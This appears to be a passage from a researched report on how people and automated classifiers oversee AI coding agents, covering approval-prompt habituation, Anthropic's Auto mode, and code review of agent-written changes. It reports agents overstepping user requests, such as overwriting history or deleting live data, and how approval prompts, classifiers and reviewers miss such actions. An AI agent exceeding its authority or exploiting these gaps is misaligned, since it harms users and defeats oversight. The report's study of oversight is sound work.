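| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
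| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the two safeguards would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than Auto mode alone. Testers caught only six of the commands that Auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference suggests that commands the software has difficulty recognising are hard for people to recognise too.

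Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved as they would at work. They had no files of their own to lose, and someone who knows an environment is artificial may reasonably approve a command they would refuse on their own computer. But knowing that the vendor was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to justify making Auto mode the default.

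Each tester saw only one planted command, so the average could hide large differences between people. Everyone might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven might catch nearly all of them, and the difference would matter to a company choosing reviewers. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different testers, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

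The results also don't include how often testers refused harmless commands. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can tell whether the late testers had become worse at recognising danger or less willing to refuse any command.

Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and how explicitly the user had asked for that harm. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, which the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do different work. The flagged sessions were also not a random sample.

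### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. It differs from the vigilance decrement, in which people miss a signal they are waiting for. An approval prompt appears in plain view and stops the work until someone answers, so a habituated person still sees it but gives the usual answer without considering the request.

Researchers studied this problem long before coding agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure, and that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and had a limited understanding of them. A warning's design also affects how people respond, so a prompt that always looks the same may be especially easy to ignore.

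Salerno and colleagues then interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

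In the same survey, however, 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% over unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if the prompt reveals the danger. A reviewer who looks out for deletions will stop at `rm` but may approve `python3 setup.py`, even if the script deletes the same files.

Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make developers much more careful with approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 64% of its 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers may think of the code as their work and the prompts as an interruption to it.

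Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey cannot show that hearing about incidents makes people less careful, but these results give little reason to expect that warnings would help. Developers who inspected code changes line by line less often approved some risky actions, including destructive commands and changes to live systems, without close review. The researchers think this may be because a line-by-line comparison gives people something concrete to check.

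An alternative to approving each action is to let people write permission rules in advance, when they have time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with per-action approval and automated review, using a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond the user's request. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules written by their 113 participants blocked less of this overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the prompts back, and then approved most of the overreach themselves.

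Another remedy is to make prompts unnecessary. Within weeks of launching Claude Code, Anthropic noticed that people were paying less attention to prompts. It responded with a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can change files in the project but cannot use the network by default. The agent needs little permission inside the sandbox, so the number of prompts fell by 84%. Actions outside it still require prompts, and a tired user can approve these by reflex.

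### Abdication or monitoring

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

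*From Delegation to Action Approval* offers some support for the view that people give up oversight as they grow used to an agent. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of all the developers kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them.

Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. Beginners who decide on each action before it runs have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse it. Users who let the agent run have to step in while it works. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of the developers said they watched the output and intervened when needed.

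The interruptions are evidence that people have not stopped supervising entirely, since interrupting requires some attention. But most of them seem to have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The developers in the survey were also much more likely to report intervening because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Someone who is good at noticing a wrong approach may still miss a command that leaks a password.

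The trends also have simpler explanations. New users approved each action partly because the default settings required it, and experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The two trends are separate averages, so they do not show that the people who stopped approving each action are the ones who interrupt.

Watching is a reasonable strategy if mistakes can be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, based on nearly a million tool calls made through its public API. In the same sample, 73% of calls appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude made these judgements from one call at a time, and Anthropic found that it often saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. The sample covers many products besides Claude Code, so the share of Claude Code prompts that concern irreversible actions may not be 0.8%.

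Anthropic concluded that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That conclusion suits a company whose customers dislike prompts, but Anthropic's later experiment suggests that compulsory approval might achieve little. The case for replacing approval with monitoring is weaker. A few months after the autonomy study, Anthropic itself called monitoring fallible because it depends on users being technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent goes off track, which is harder with more complicated commands and several agents. A fair comparison would plant dangerous commands in sessions that people only watch, and count how many they stop in time.

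### When an automated check decides

Anthropic's replacement for most approval prompts is Auto mode, which launched as a preview for team customers in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and opened to all Claude Code users in July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the main individual and team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would also be the default in most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week.

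In the design that Anthropic described in March, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since the user can review and reverse such edits. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block each one. A fast first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reasons through each flagged action. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first pass flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to allow an action.

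The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. It later missed a smaller share, 11%, in the experiment with testers, perhaps because the planted commands were more obviously dangerous or because Anthropic had improved the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. A person answering a prompt also has to judge what the user wanted, but they already know this if they set the task themselves.

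For this reason, Anthropic concedes that Auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It did better than the average tester, but it may not do better than a careful engineer working on their own project. An outside benchmark cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* also found that when instructions were deliberately ambiguous, automated permission systems let through some actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

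Users and administrators still set the limits by choosing which code repositories and web domains the classifier trusts, and by writing rules that always block an action or always require approval for it. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules apply before the classifier, so a company could require approval for every command that touches its customer database. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

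The October change brings Auto mode to many people who could not judge a shell command. Their approval was a weak safeguard, so they lose little when the prompts disappear. But they are also less able to write good rules or notice what the classifier has missed.

Software engineers do much of the remaining review after the agent has finished. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, agents work in Auto mode and engineers receive the results as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they become part of the main code.

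## How fast people review code and what they find

A pull request gives a reviewer far more information than an approval prompt. It shows every changed line beside the old version, usually with a description from the author. The main code stays unchanged during the review. Developers have reviewed one another's changes for decades, and researchers have measured how fast they review and how many faults they find.

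### Inspections and pull requests

If the agent in the repair job had submitted its fix as a pull request, the reviewer would have seen one changed file, auth.ts. They would have read the description, compared the old and new lines, and perhaps opened other files to see what depends on the changed lines. They could then have commented on particular lines, asked for changes or approved the fix. Eye-tracking research summarised in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* found that reviewers tend to read through all of the code before they examine individual lines, and that people who spent longer on this first pass found the fault sooner.

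Reviewers usually work alone, at times that suit them, and without a set method. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 14% of merged, human-written pull requests in the public projects it sampled got no review.

Modern review grew out of a much stricter procedure, which Michael Fagan of IBM described in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. An inspection needs about four people: a moderator, ideally from another project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Each first studies the material alone. They then meet, and one of them, usually the coder, talks through every piece of logic and every branch while the others look for errors using a checklist. The team records errors without discussing solutions. The coder then fixes them, and the moderator checks the fixes. If more than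 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan advised teams to limit sessions to two hours and hold at most two a day. Most teams found fewer errors after two hours but recovered after doing something else, as participants in Mackworth's clock-watching experiments did after a break.

### Rates and yields

For systems software, such as an operating system, Fagan gave rates of about 125 lines an hour for reviewers reading on their own and 150 for the review meeting. Reviewers of an application program at the insurer Aetna went faster, at 709 lines an hour on their own and 539 in the meeting.

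Aetna's inspections found 38 errors per 1,000 lines, and later testing found another eight. No more turned up in six months of use, so the inspections had found 82% of the known errors. But this was a single program of 4,439 lines. The 82% also combines a design inspection with a later code inspection, whereas someone reviewing a pull request inspects only the code. In one systems project, the two kinds of inspection together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

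*A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, drew on several hundred inspections to relate the effort spent per thousand lines of code to how effective the inspection was. Engineers used the result to set recommended reading rates.

The best-known figures for modern review come from Cisco. SmartBear, which sells review software, calls its study there the largest published case study of code review. According to the company's summary in CM Crossroads, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months. They completed 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines in total. The summary recommends the following limits:

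- 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400
- no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour
- no more than 60 to 90 minutes in one session

Above 1,000 lines an hour, it concludes, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all.

The limits are based on defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Finding six defects gives a density of 30 in a 200-line review and 10 in a 600-line review. Density fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines, and the company took this to mean that reviewers were less effective. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the lower density does not show that reviewers missed more of them. Long changes often include repetitive or moved code with fewer defects per line, and people may read quickly because the code is simple.

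The study also defined defects generously. According to Conley, a blogger who went through it in detail, it counted any code change that would not have happened without the review, which could include a better variable name. He also points out that reviewers took very different amounts of time over the same code. The totals work out at an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few enormous reviews may have raised that average.

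In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the code's author added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews found barely any defects. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. The company read 300 such reviews and chose the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes and looked at other parts of the code. This shows that the reviewers were paying attention, but it doesn't measure how many defects they missed.

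### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure detection probability properly if they plant the faults themselves. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) asked 50 people, nearly all professional developers, to review three changes to a text editor and look only for errors that would make the program behave incorrectly.

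| Lines shown | Faults | Average found | Average time | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3 | 1.76 (59%) | 8.5 minutes | 220 |
| 233 | 10 | 3.50 (35%) | 26.9 minutes | 520 |
| 490 | 9 | 3.16 (35%) | 23.9 minutes | 1,230 |

People read the longest change more than twice as fast as the middle one and found the same share of the faults in each. The longest change was mostly relocated code, while the middle one had more complicated logic, so lines per hour is a crude measure of how carefully people review code.

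The changes also contained different faults, some harder to find than others. For a fairer comparison, Baum and colleagues planted the same type of fault, a call that passes two values in the wrong order, in both the shortest and the longest change. In the 31-line change, 38 of the 50 reviewers found it. The 490-line change contained two such faults, which 19 and 16 reviewers found. The short change always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. But reviewers found the faults in the long change about equally often whether they reviewed it second or third.

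These rates may overstate how well reviewers do. Of the 92 people who submitted the first review, 42 did not finish the experiment, and those who stayed were probably more persistent. Faults were also far more common than in ordinary work, which tends to make people better at finding them. On the other hand, none of the reviewers had worked on the editor before, and a reviewer who knew the code might have done better.

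In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants to review a code change without telling them that it contained faults. The change had five files of about 50 lines each, with one fault in the first file and another in the last. About half of the participants found each fault, a quarter found both, and 30 (28%) found neither. The change totalled about 250 lines, more than the 200 that the Cisco summary recommends but below its maximum of 400.

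### Why detection falls as changes grow

One reason is that a reviewer has to compare different parts of a change. In the text editor, one file defined an operation that took a column's old position and then its new one, while another file passed the new position first. Each file looks fine on its own. Researchers call such a fault delocalised, because finding it means combining information from separate places. The 31-line change had two files, which make one pair to compare, while the larger changes each had seven files, which make 21 pairs. Most pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer has to work out which ones matter to each other.

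People can hold only a few items in working memory, so those with more capacity should be better at finding delocalised faults, which are spread across several parts of the code. Baum and colleagues found a modest correlation (0.24) between participants' working memory scores and the number of delocalised faults they found, and almost none (−0.01) for other faults. The number of faults people found was more strongly related to how long they spent on the review.

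The order of the files also affects how much attention each one gets. GitHub lists files alphabetically by default, and Bacchelli (2022) reports that people start with the first file in more than half of reviews. In the five-file experiment, one of the planted faults denied level 2 customers a discount meant for membership levels 2 to 4. When the file containing this fault came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the fault, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. Fregnan and colleagues found no reliable effect of position for the other fault. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet most thought position had made no difference to them.

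Showing files in a better order might help reviewers. In a trial described in *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), 29 expert reviewers made 23% more comments when software rearranged the files. But more comments don't necessarily mean more faults found, and the text-editor experiment, which also tested different orders, was inconclusive about whether order affected efficiency.

A much larger study gives mixed support to the advice to keep changes small. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests with two or more files. Each extra file cut the odds that a given file received any comment by 8.7%, so ten extra files would cut them by about 60%. They also checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix, as a sign that the review had missed something. The rate of such fixes was only very weakly related to a file's position, at 56.7% for files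 listed first and 61.5% for those listed 30th. It was lowest, at 35%, for pull requests with ten files, and above 60% for those with two or three.

If small changes are easier to review, the smallest should have done best. But the bug-fix measure is loose. It relies on words such as "fix" and "error" in the developers' notes, 57% of all the files met it, and the bug may have been unrelated to the earlier change. Small pull requests may also involve files that people are constantly repairing. The experiments with planted faults are better evidence about detection, but the larger study gives good reason not to assume that a small change is safe or that a heavily discussed one was thoroughly checked.

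### Reading a 5,000-line change

At 400 lines an hour, the middle of the range in the Cisco advice, a reviewer needs

5,000 ÷ 400 = 12.5 hours

to read a 5,000-line change once. With a limit of 400 lines per session, that makes 13 sessions. The recommended range of 300 to 500 lines an hour gives between 10 and 17 hours. Bacchelli cites a survey in which about 70% of developers spent two to eight hours a week on review. For them, this one change would take up all of their reviewing time for somewhere between a week and a half and six weeks.

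A formal inspection would take much longer. At Fagan's rates for systems code, each of the four people would prepare for 40 hours and then spend 33 hours in meetings, for a total of about 290 working hours, not including the time to fix errors.

Large changes rarely get that much time. Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues studied nine million reviewed changes at Google in *Modern Code Review* (2018). The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week on reviews, and developers who submitted very large changes typically waited about five hours for the first feedback. A reviewer who spent all five hours on a 5,000-line change would have to read 1,000 lines an hour to finish it. The Cisco study suggests that reviewers working at that speed are probably not really looking at the code. But the reviewer might send comments before reaching the end, or skim generated code.

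The author could split the work into 25 changes of 200 lines. The median change at Google was only 24 lines long. Each review would be manageable, but the reviews would still take 12.5 hours in total, and the two halves of a delocalised fault might end up in separate pull requests, perhaps with different reviewers.

### What reviewers mostly find

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. Suggestions for making the code clearer or more consistent were about twice as common. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept the team aware of changes and produced alternative solutions. The hardest part for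 reviewers was understanding the change.

Sadowski and colleagues report that an early Google employee introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Developers there also valued it for teaching, keeping to shared standards, and preventing accidents.

Rahman and colleagues cite research in which 75% of the defects found in review made the code harder to maintain or extend but did not stop it from working. A team may therefore be satisfied with its reviews even if they catch few of the faults that would affect users, particularly if it relies on automatic tools to catch those.

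### What automatic tools miss

Such tools catch many faults before a reviewer sees the code. A type checker checks that each value is the expected kind, such as a number or text. Static analysis looks for suspicious patterns without running the program, while tests run it.

The second fault in the five-file experiment was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program double the cost of shipping to Britain. Static analysers commonly warn about this pattern. The discount fault breaks no general rule, so a tool could detect it only if someone had specified what level 2 customers were supposed to get. A test for level 2 would catch it, but a programmer who forgot that case in the code could easily forget it in the tests too.

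The swapped column positions are both whole numbers, so a type checker accepts them in either order. A test would catch the mistake only if it moved a column more than one place, because moving a column one place exchanges it with its neighbour, which gives the same result in either direction.

Omissions are especially hard for tools to detect, because there is no faulty line to flag. At Aetna, 51% of the errors found in inspections were logic errors, and Fagan notes that most of these were things missing from the program. Tests can also reflect the programmer's misunderstanding of the task, in which case a program that does the wrong thing passes them all. A reviewer who knows what the user asked for can catch this error.

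Aetna's teams inspected the code before testing it, so the 82% of errors they found includes some that tests would probably have caught. Reviewers today often receive code that has already passed its tests. The remaining faults are likely to be rarer and less obvious than those in Aetna's program, so reviewers will probably find a smaller share of them.

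## What happened to code review when agents wrote the changes

The experiments on review speed and planted faults used code that people had written. For code written by agents, the most detailed record comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized firm with several hundred engineers that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set the engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

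### A company that set out to double its output

The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Early adopters of AI were already far more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 (a factor of 1.3) while comparable colleagues went from 20 to 22 (a factor of 1.1), the estimated effect of AI would be 1.3 ÷ 1.1, or an 18% increase.

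This method works only if the adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues' output. The adopters' output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption, but the method cannot rule out that some people changed other habits in the month they started using AI.

Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% as soon as they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The exact size is uncertain because estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

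The size of the increase matters more to reviewers than its cause. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. With the line counts of the very largest pull requests capped, the average developer changed 5,246 lines a month before the target and 12,505 in April 2026. At 400 lines an hour, reading a month's changes would have taken 13 hours before the target and 31 hours in April. If each developer reviewed as much code as they changed, their review time would grow from three hours a week to seven, near the top of the two to eight hours that most developers spend on review.

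Other companies may see a smaller increase in changes, because this one paid for AI tools without limiting how much anyone used them, and much of its code was fairly new. Adopting the tools raised output by 44% in repositories (where a project's code and history are stored) created since 2022, but the 12% gain in older ones could have been due to chance.

### Who reviewed the extra changes

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company absorbed much of the increase with AI reviewers, programs that read a pull request and post comments on it. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review soon after the company announced its target. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

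Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed near half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

Percentages hide how much the quantities changed. If the starting shares applied in early 2025, then for every 100 pull requests at that time there were 310 in April 2026, divided roughly as follows:

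| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests in total, but there were 50% more reviewers, so each person commented about as often as before. We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

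A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add. When people at this company did review AI-written changes, they seem to have done so with some care. After adjusting for size, pull requests with the AI label received 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They did not go through more rounds of revision.

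Careful review also stayed slow. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first saved change to the merge, but this later fell. Among pull requests that a person had commented on, the figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. He et al. conclude that the company caught up by sending fewer changes through careful human review, not by reviewing faster. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

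### Review in open-source AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) mainly proposes a way to test whether researchers understand their AI-written work, but it also analyses a much wider range of projects, covering 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. The analysis compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

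Bodkin and colleagues counted a pull request as AI-written if it carried a trace such as a "Generated with Claude Code" footer or an agent's account name. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests carried one. Many tools leave no trace, so some of the other pull requests must also be AI-written.

Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of these other pull requests throughout the nine months, much as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written ones was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests.

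A small example shows how both results can be true. One project has 20 contributors and reviews 80 of its 100 AI-written pull requests. Another has two contributors and reviews 50 of its 100. Counting every pull request equally gives a review rate of 130 ÷ 200, or 65%. Weighting each project's rate by its number of contributors gives (20 × 80% + 2 × 50%) ÷ 22, or 77%, because the larger project gets ten times the weight.

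The weighted figure suggests that most developers work on projects that review agents' code about as often as other code. The unweighted figure is more relevant to how many faults reach users, because a pull request can introduce a fault even if few people work on the project.

Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The review rate for their work fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% in 2026, although it fell less in repositories that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts "fleet operators", but selected them by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI. About half of these accounts' work already went unreviewed before agents were common, so high volume seems to reduce review whoever writes the code.

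According to the monthly counts for March 2026, these few accounts produced 12% of merged pull requests but about a third of those merged without review. The amount of unreviewed code can therefore grow even while the review rate for everyone else stays stable.

Comments have not kept pace with the code either. In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments for every 1,000 lines they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for AI-written pull requests and 46% for others. The rate could have fallen because reviewers commented less, or because they commented as often while the amount of code grew. The median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. The second explanation would match what happened at the company, where the number of comments per reviewer stayed constant as the amount of code multiplied.

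### What people write on agents' pull requests

A reviewer's comment may be an instruction to an AI tool rather than an assessment of the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared comments on agents' and people's pull requests in the same popular repositories. People visibly took part in about 30% of the pull requests in each group. On agents' pull requests, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's. Excluding these and commands to other automated systems left 66% of the human comments on agents' pull requests and 94% on people's.

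Even the remaining comments include many that don't assess the code, such as "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me). But a reviewer can also give an instruction as a result of reading the code carefully. A reviewer who tells an agent to give level 2 customers their missing discount has found a fault, although Duma and colleagues would count the comment as steering the agent.

Estimates of how often agents' work is reviewed vary widely. In Duma and colleagues' larger sample of 33,596 agent pull requests, 61% had no recorded review and only 16% showed any human participation. Duma and colleagues had to count silent approvals as no review, whereas Bodkin and colleagues counted any formal review by a person. At a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where people approved about half of pull requests without comment, the treatment of silent approvals alone could change the estimate by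 about 50 percentage points.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for pull requests written by people. They contrast this with research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The two findings are compatible, because a project can start requiring human approval for every change while each approval becomes more routine.

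For 40% of agent pull requests in the same public projects, the developer who had started the agent was the only person who examined the changes. The corresponding share for human-written pull requests was about 22%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work appears to get more independent review than people's if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

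A fall in human review would matter less if AI reviewers found the same faults. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared 281 pull requests that had comments only from automated reviewers with 1,176 that had comments only from people. Projects merged 45% of the first group and 68% of the second. In most of the first group's 98 abandoned pull requests, a keyword check classed fewer than a third of the comments as raising a substantial problem.

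Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noisy comments contributed to pull requests being abandoned. But they did not measure the noise in merged pull requests, so the comments on the abandoned ones may not have been worse. Maintainers might also have ignored changes they didn't want, leaving only the automated comments. And a low merge rate does not show that AI reviewers miss faults, since reviewers are supposed to reject bad changes.

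Reviewers seem to want evidence that a person takes responsibility for the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason for rejection. Respondents were more willing to review an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason connected to the project, checks beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to work out the purpose and check the code from scratch, and so spends some of the time the author saved.

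### A theory built from practitioners' comments

Agarwal and colleagues looked at what software developers write on blogs and Reddit to find out why people might read agents' code less closely, which counts of reviews and comments do not explain. They collected 38,709 documents, used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and then built a causal diagram, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

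In the diagram, a growing volume of code increases the load on reviewers, who then read less deeply and find fewer faults. The load also wears down their motivation, which makes them read even less deeply. The tidy, conventional look of agent-written code adds to the problem, and one practitioner complained that senior engineers were "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Reviewers also struggle to find out why the code is the way it is, because no human author formed an intention they could ask about.

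Reviewers who distrust AI-written code read it more closely, find more faults and take longer. A fast approval could come from an expert who understood the change quickly or from someone who skimmed it, and you can't tell which from the approval time alone.

Reviewers who skim a change do not learn how the code works, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change and more likely to skim that too. If this is right, a company could gradually lose its ability to review code without anyone deciding to give it up.

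Practitioners disagree about whether fully automated review improves or harms the quality and security of code. How rules about who must review what affect delays is also disputed. Such rules can shorten delays if they require human approval only for risky changes, but lengthen them if they require it for every change.

The theory is a set of hypotheses. Some of the sources were promoting review tools, and language models may have written others. The idea that a heavier load leads to shallower reading does fit the company's records, where reviewers with twice the load gave twice as many silent approvals. But those records do not show how closely anyone read the code.

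### Whether flat revert rates show that less review is safe

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company. Their share of individual developers' pull requests also did not rise after those developers adopted AI. If thinner review had let many more serious faults through, reverts should have become more common.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written work. In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were apparently busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repairs.

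The loss of human review may have done little harm. Even before the surge, reviewers had commented on only 39% of pull requests, and at Microsoft only about one review comment in seven concerned a defect. AI reviewers may also have caught some of the problems that people no longer looked for. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

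These gaps are serious because reverts and human review tend to catch different problems. A team usually reverts a change when someone notices the fault quickly and undoing the change is easier than fixing it. A wrong discount for one group of customers might go unnoticed for months. By then other code may depend on the change, so an engineer will probably fix the fault instead. Teams rarely revert code that works but is hard to maintain, though reviewers find this kind of problem most often. When fewer people read the code, it also becomes less likely that anyone will notice a fault and revert the change.

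The check on follow-up fixes has a similar weakness, since it counts only fixes by the same author within two weeks. Across the whole company, bug fixes were the fastest-growing type of pull request. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 each developer was making 2.6 times as many fixes and 2.1 times as many new features because of AI. Agents may have introduced more bugs, or they may have made it easier to fix old ones. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, which might have shown which explanation was right.

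Even if less thorough review let more faults through, the revert rate might barely change. Suppose one pull request in ten has a fault, reviewers who comment catch 35% of the faults they see (the rate for longer changes in the planted-fault experiment), and silent approvals and AI reviews catch none. With comments on 39% of pull requests, about 86 faults per 1,000 pull requests would reach the main code. With comments on 21%, about 93 would. If one in ten of those faults led to a revert, the revert rate would rise from 0.86% to 0.93%. A standard statistical test would need around 350,000 pull requests from each period to detect that difference reliably, and He and colleagues had 196,212 in total.

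On these assumptions, thinner review increases faults per pull request by only 7%. Volume has a much larger effect. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, the total number of faults reaching the code would more than triple, while the revert rate would stay almost flat. The effect of thinner review would be larger if silent approvals once involved careful reading and no longer do, and smaller if AI reviewers catch many of the same faults.

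Flat revert rates therefore make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they cannot show that less human review is safe. Some older evidence suggests that review matters. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of human-written code in which participation in review predicted how many defects appeared after release.

### Data that would decide the dispute

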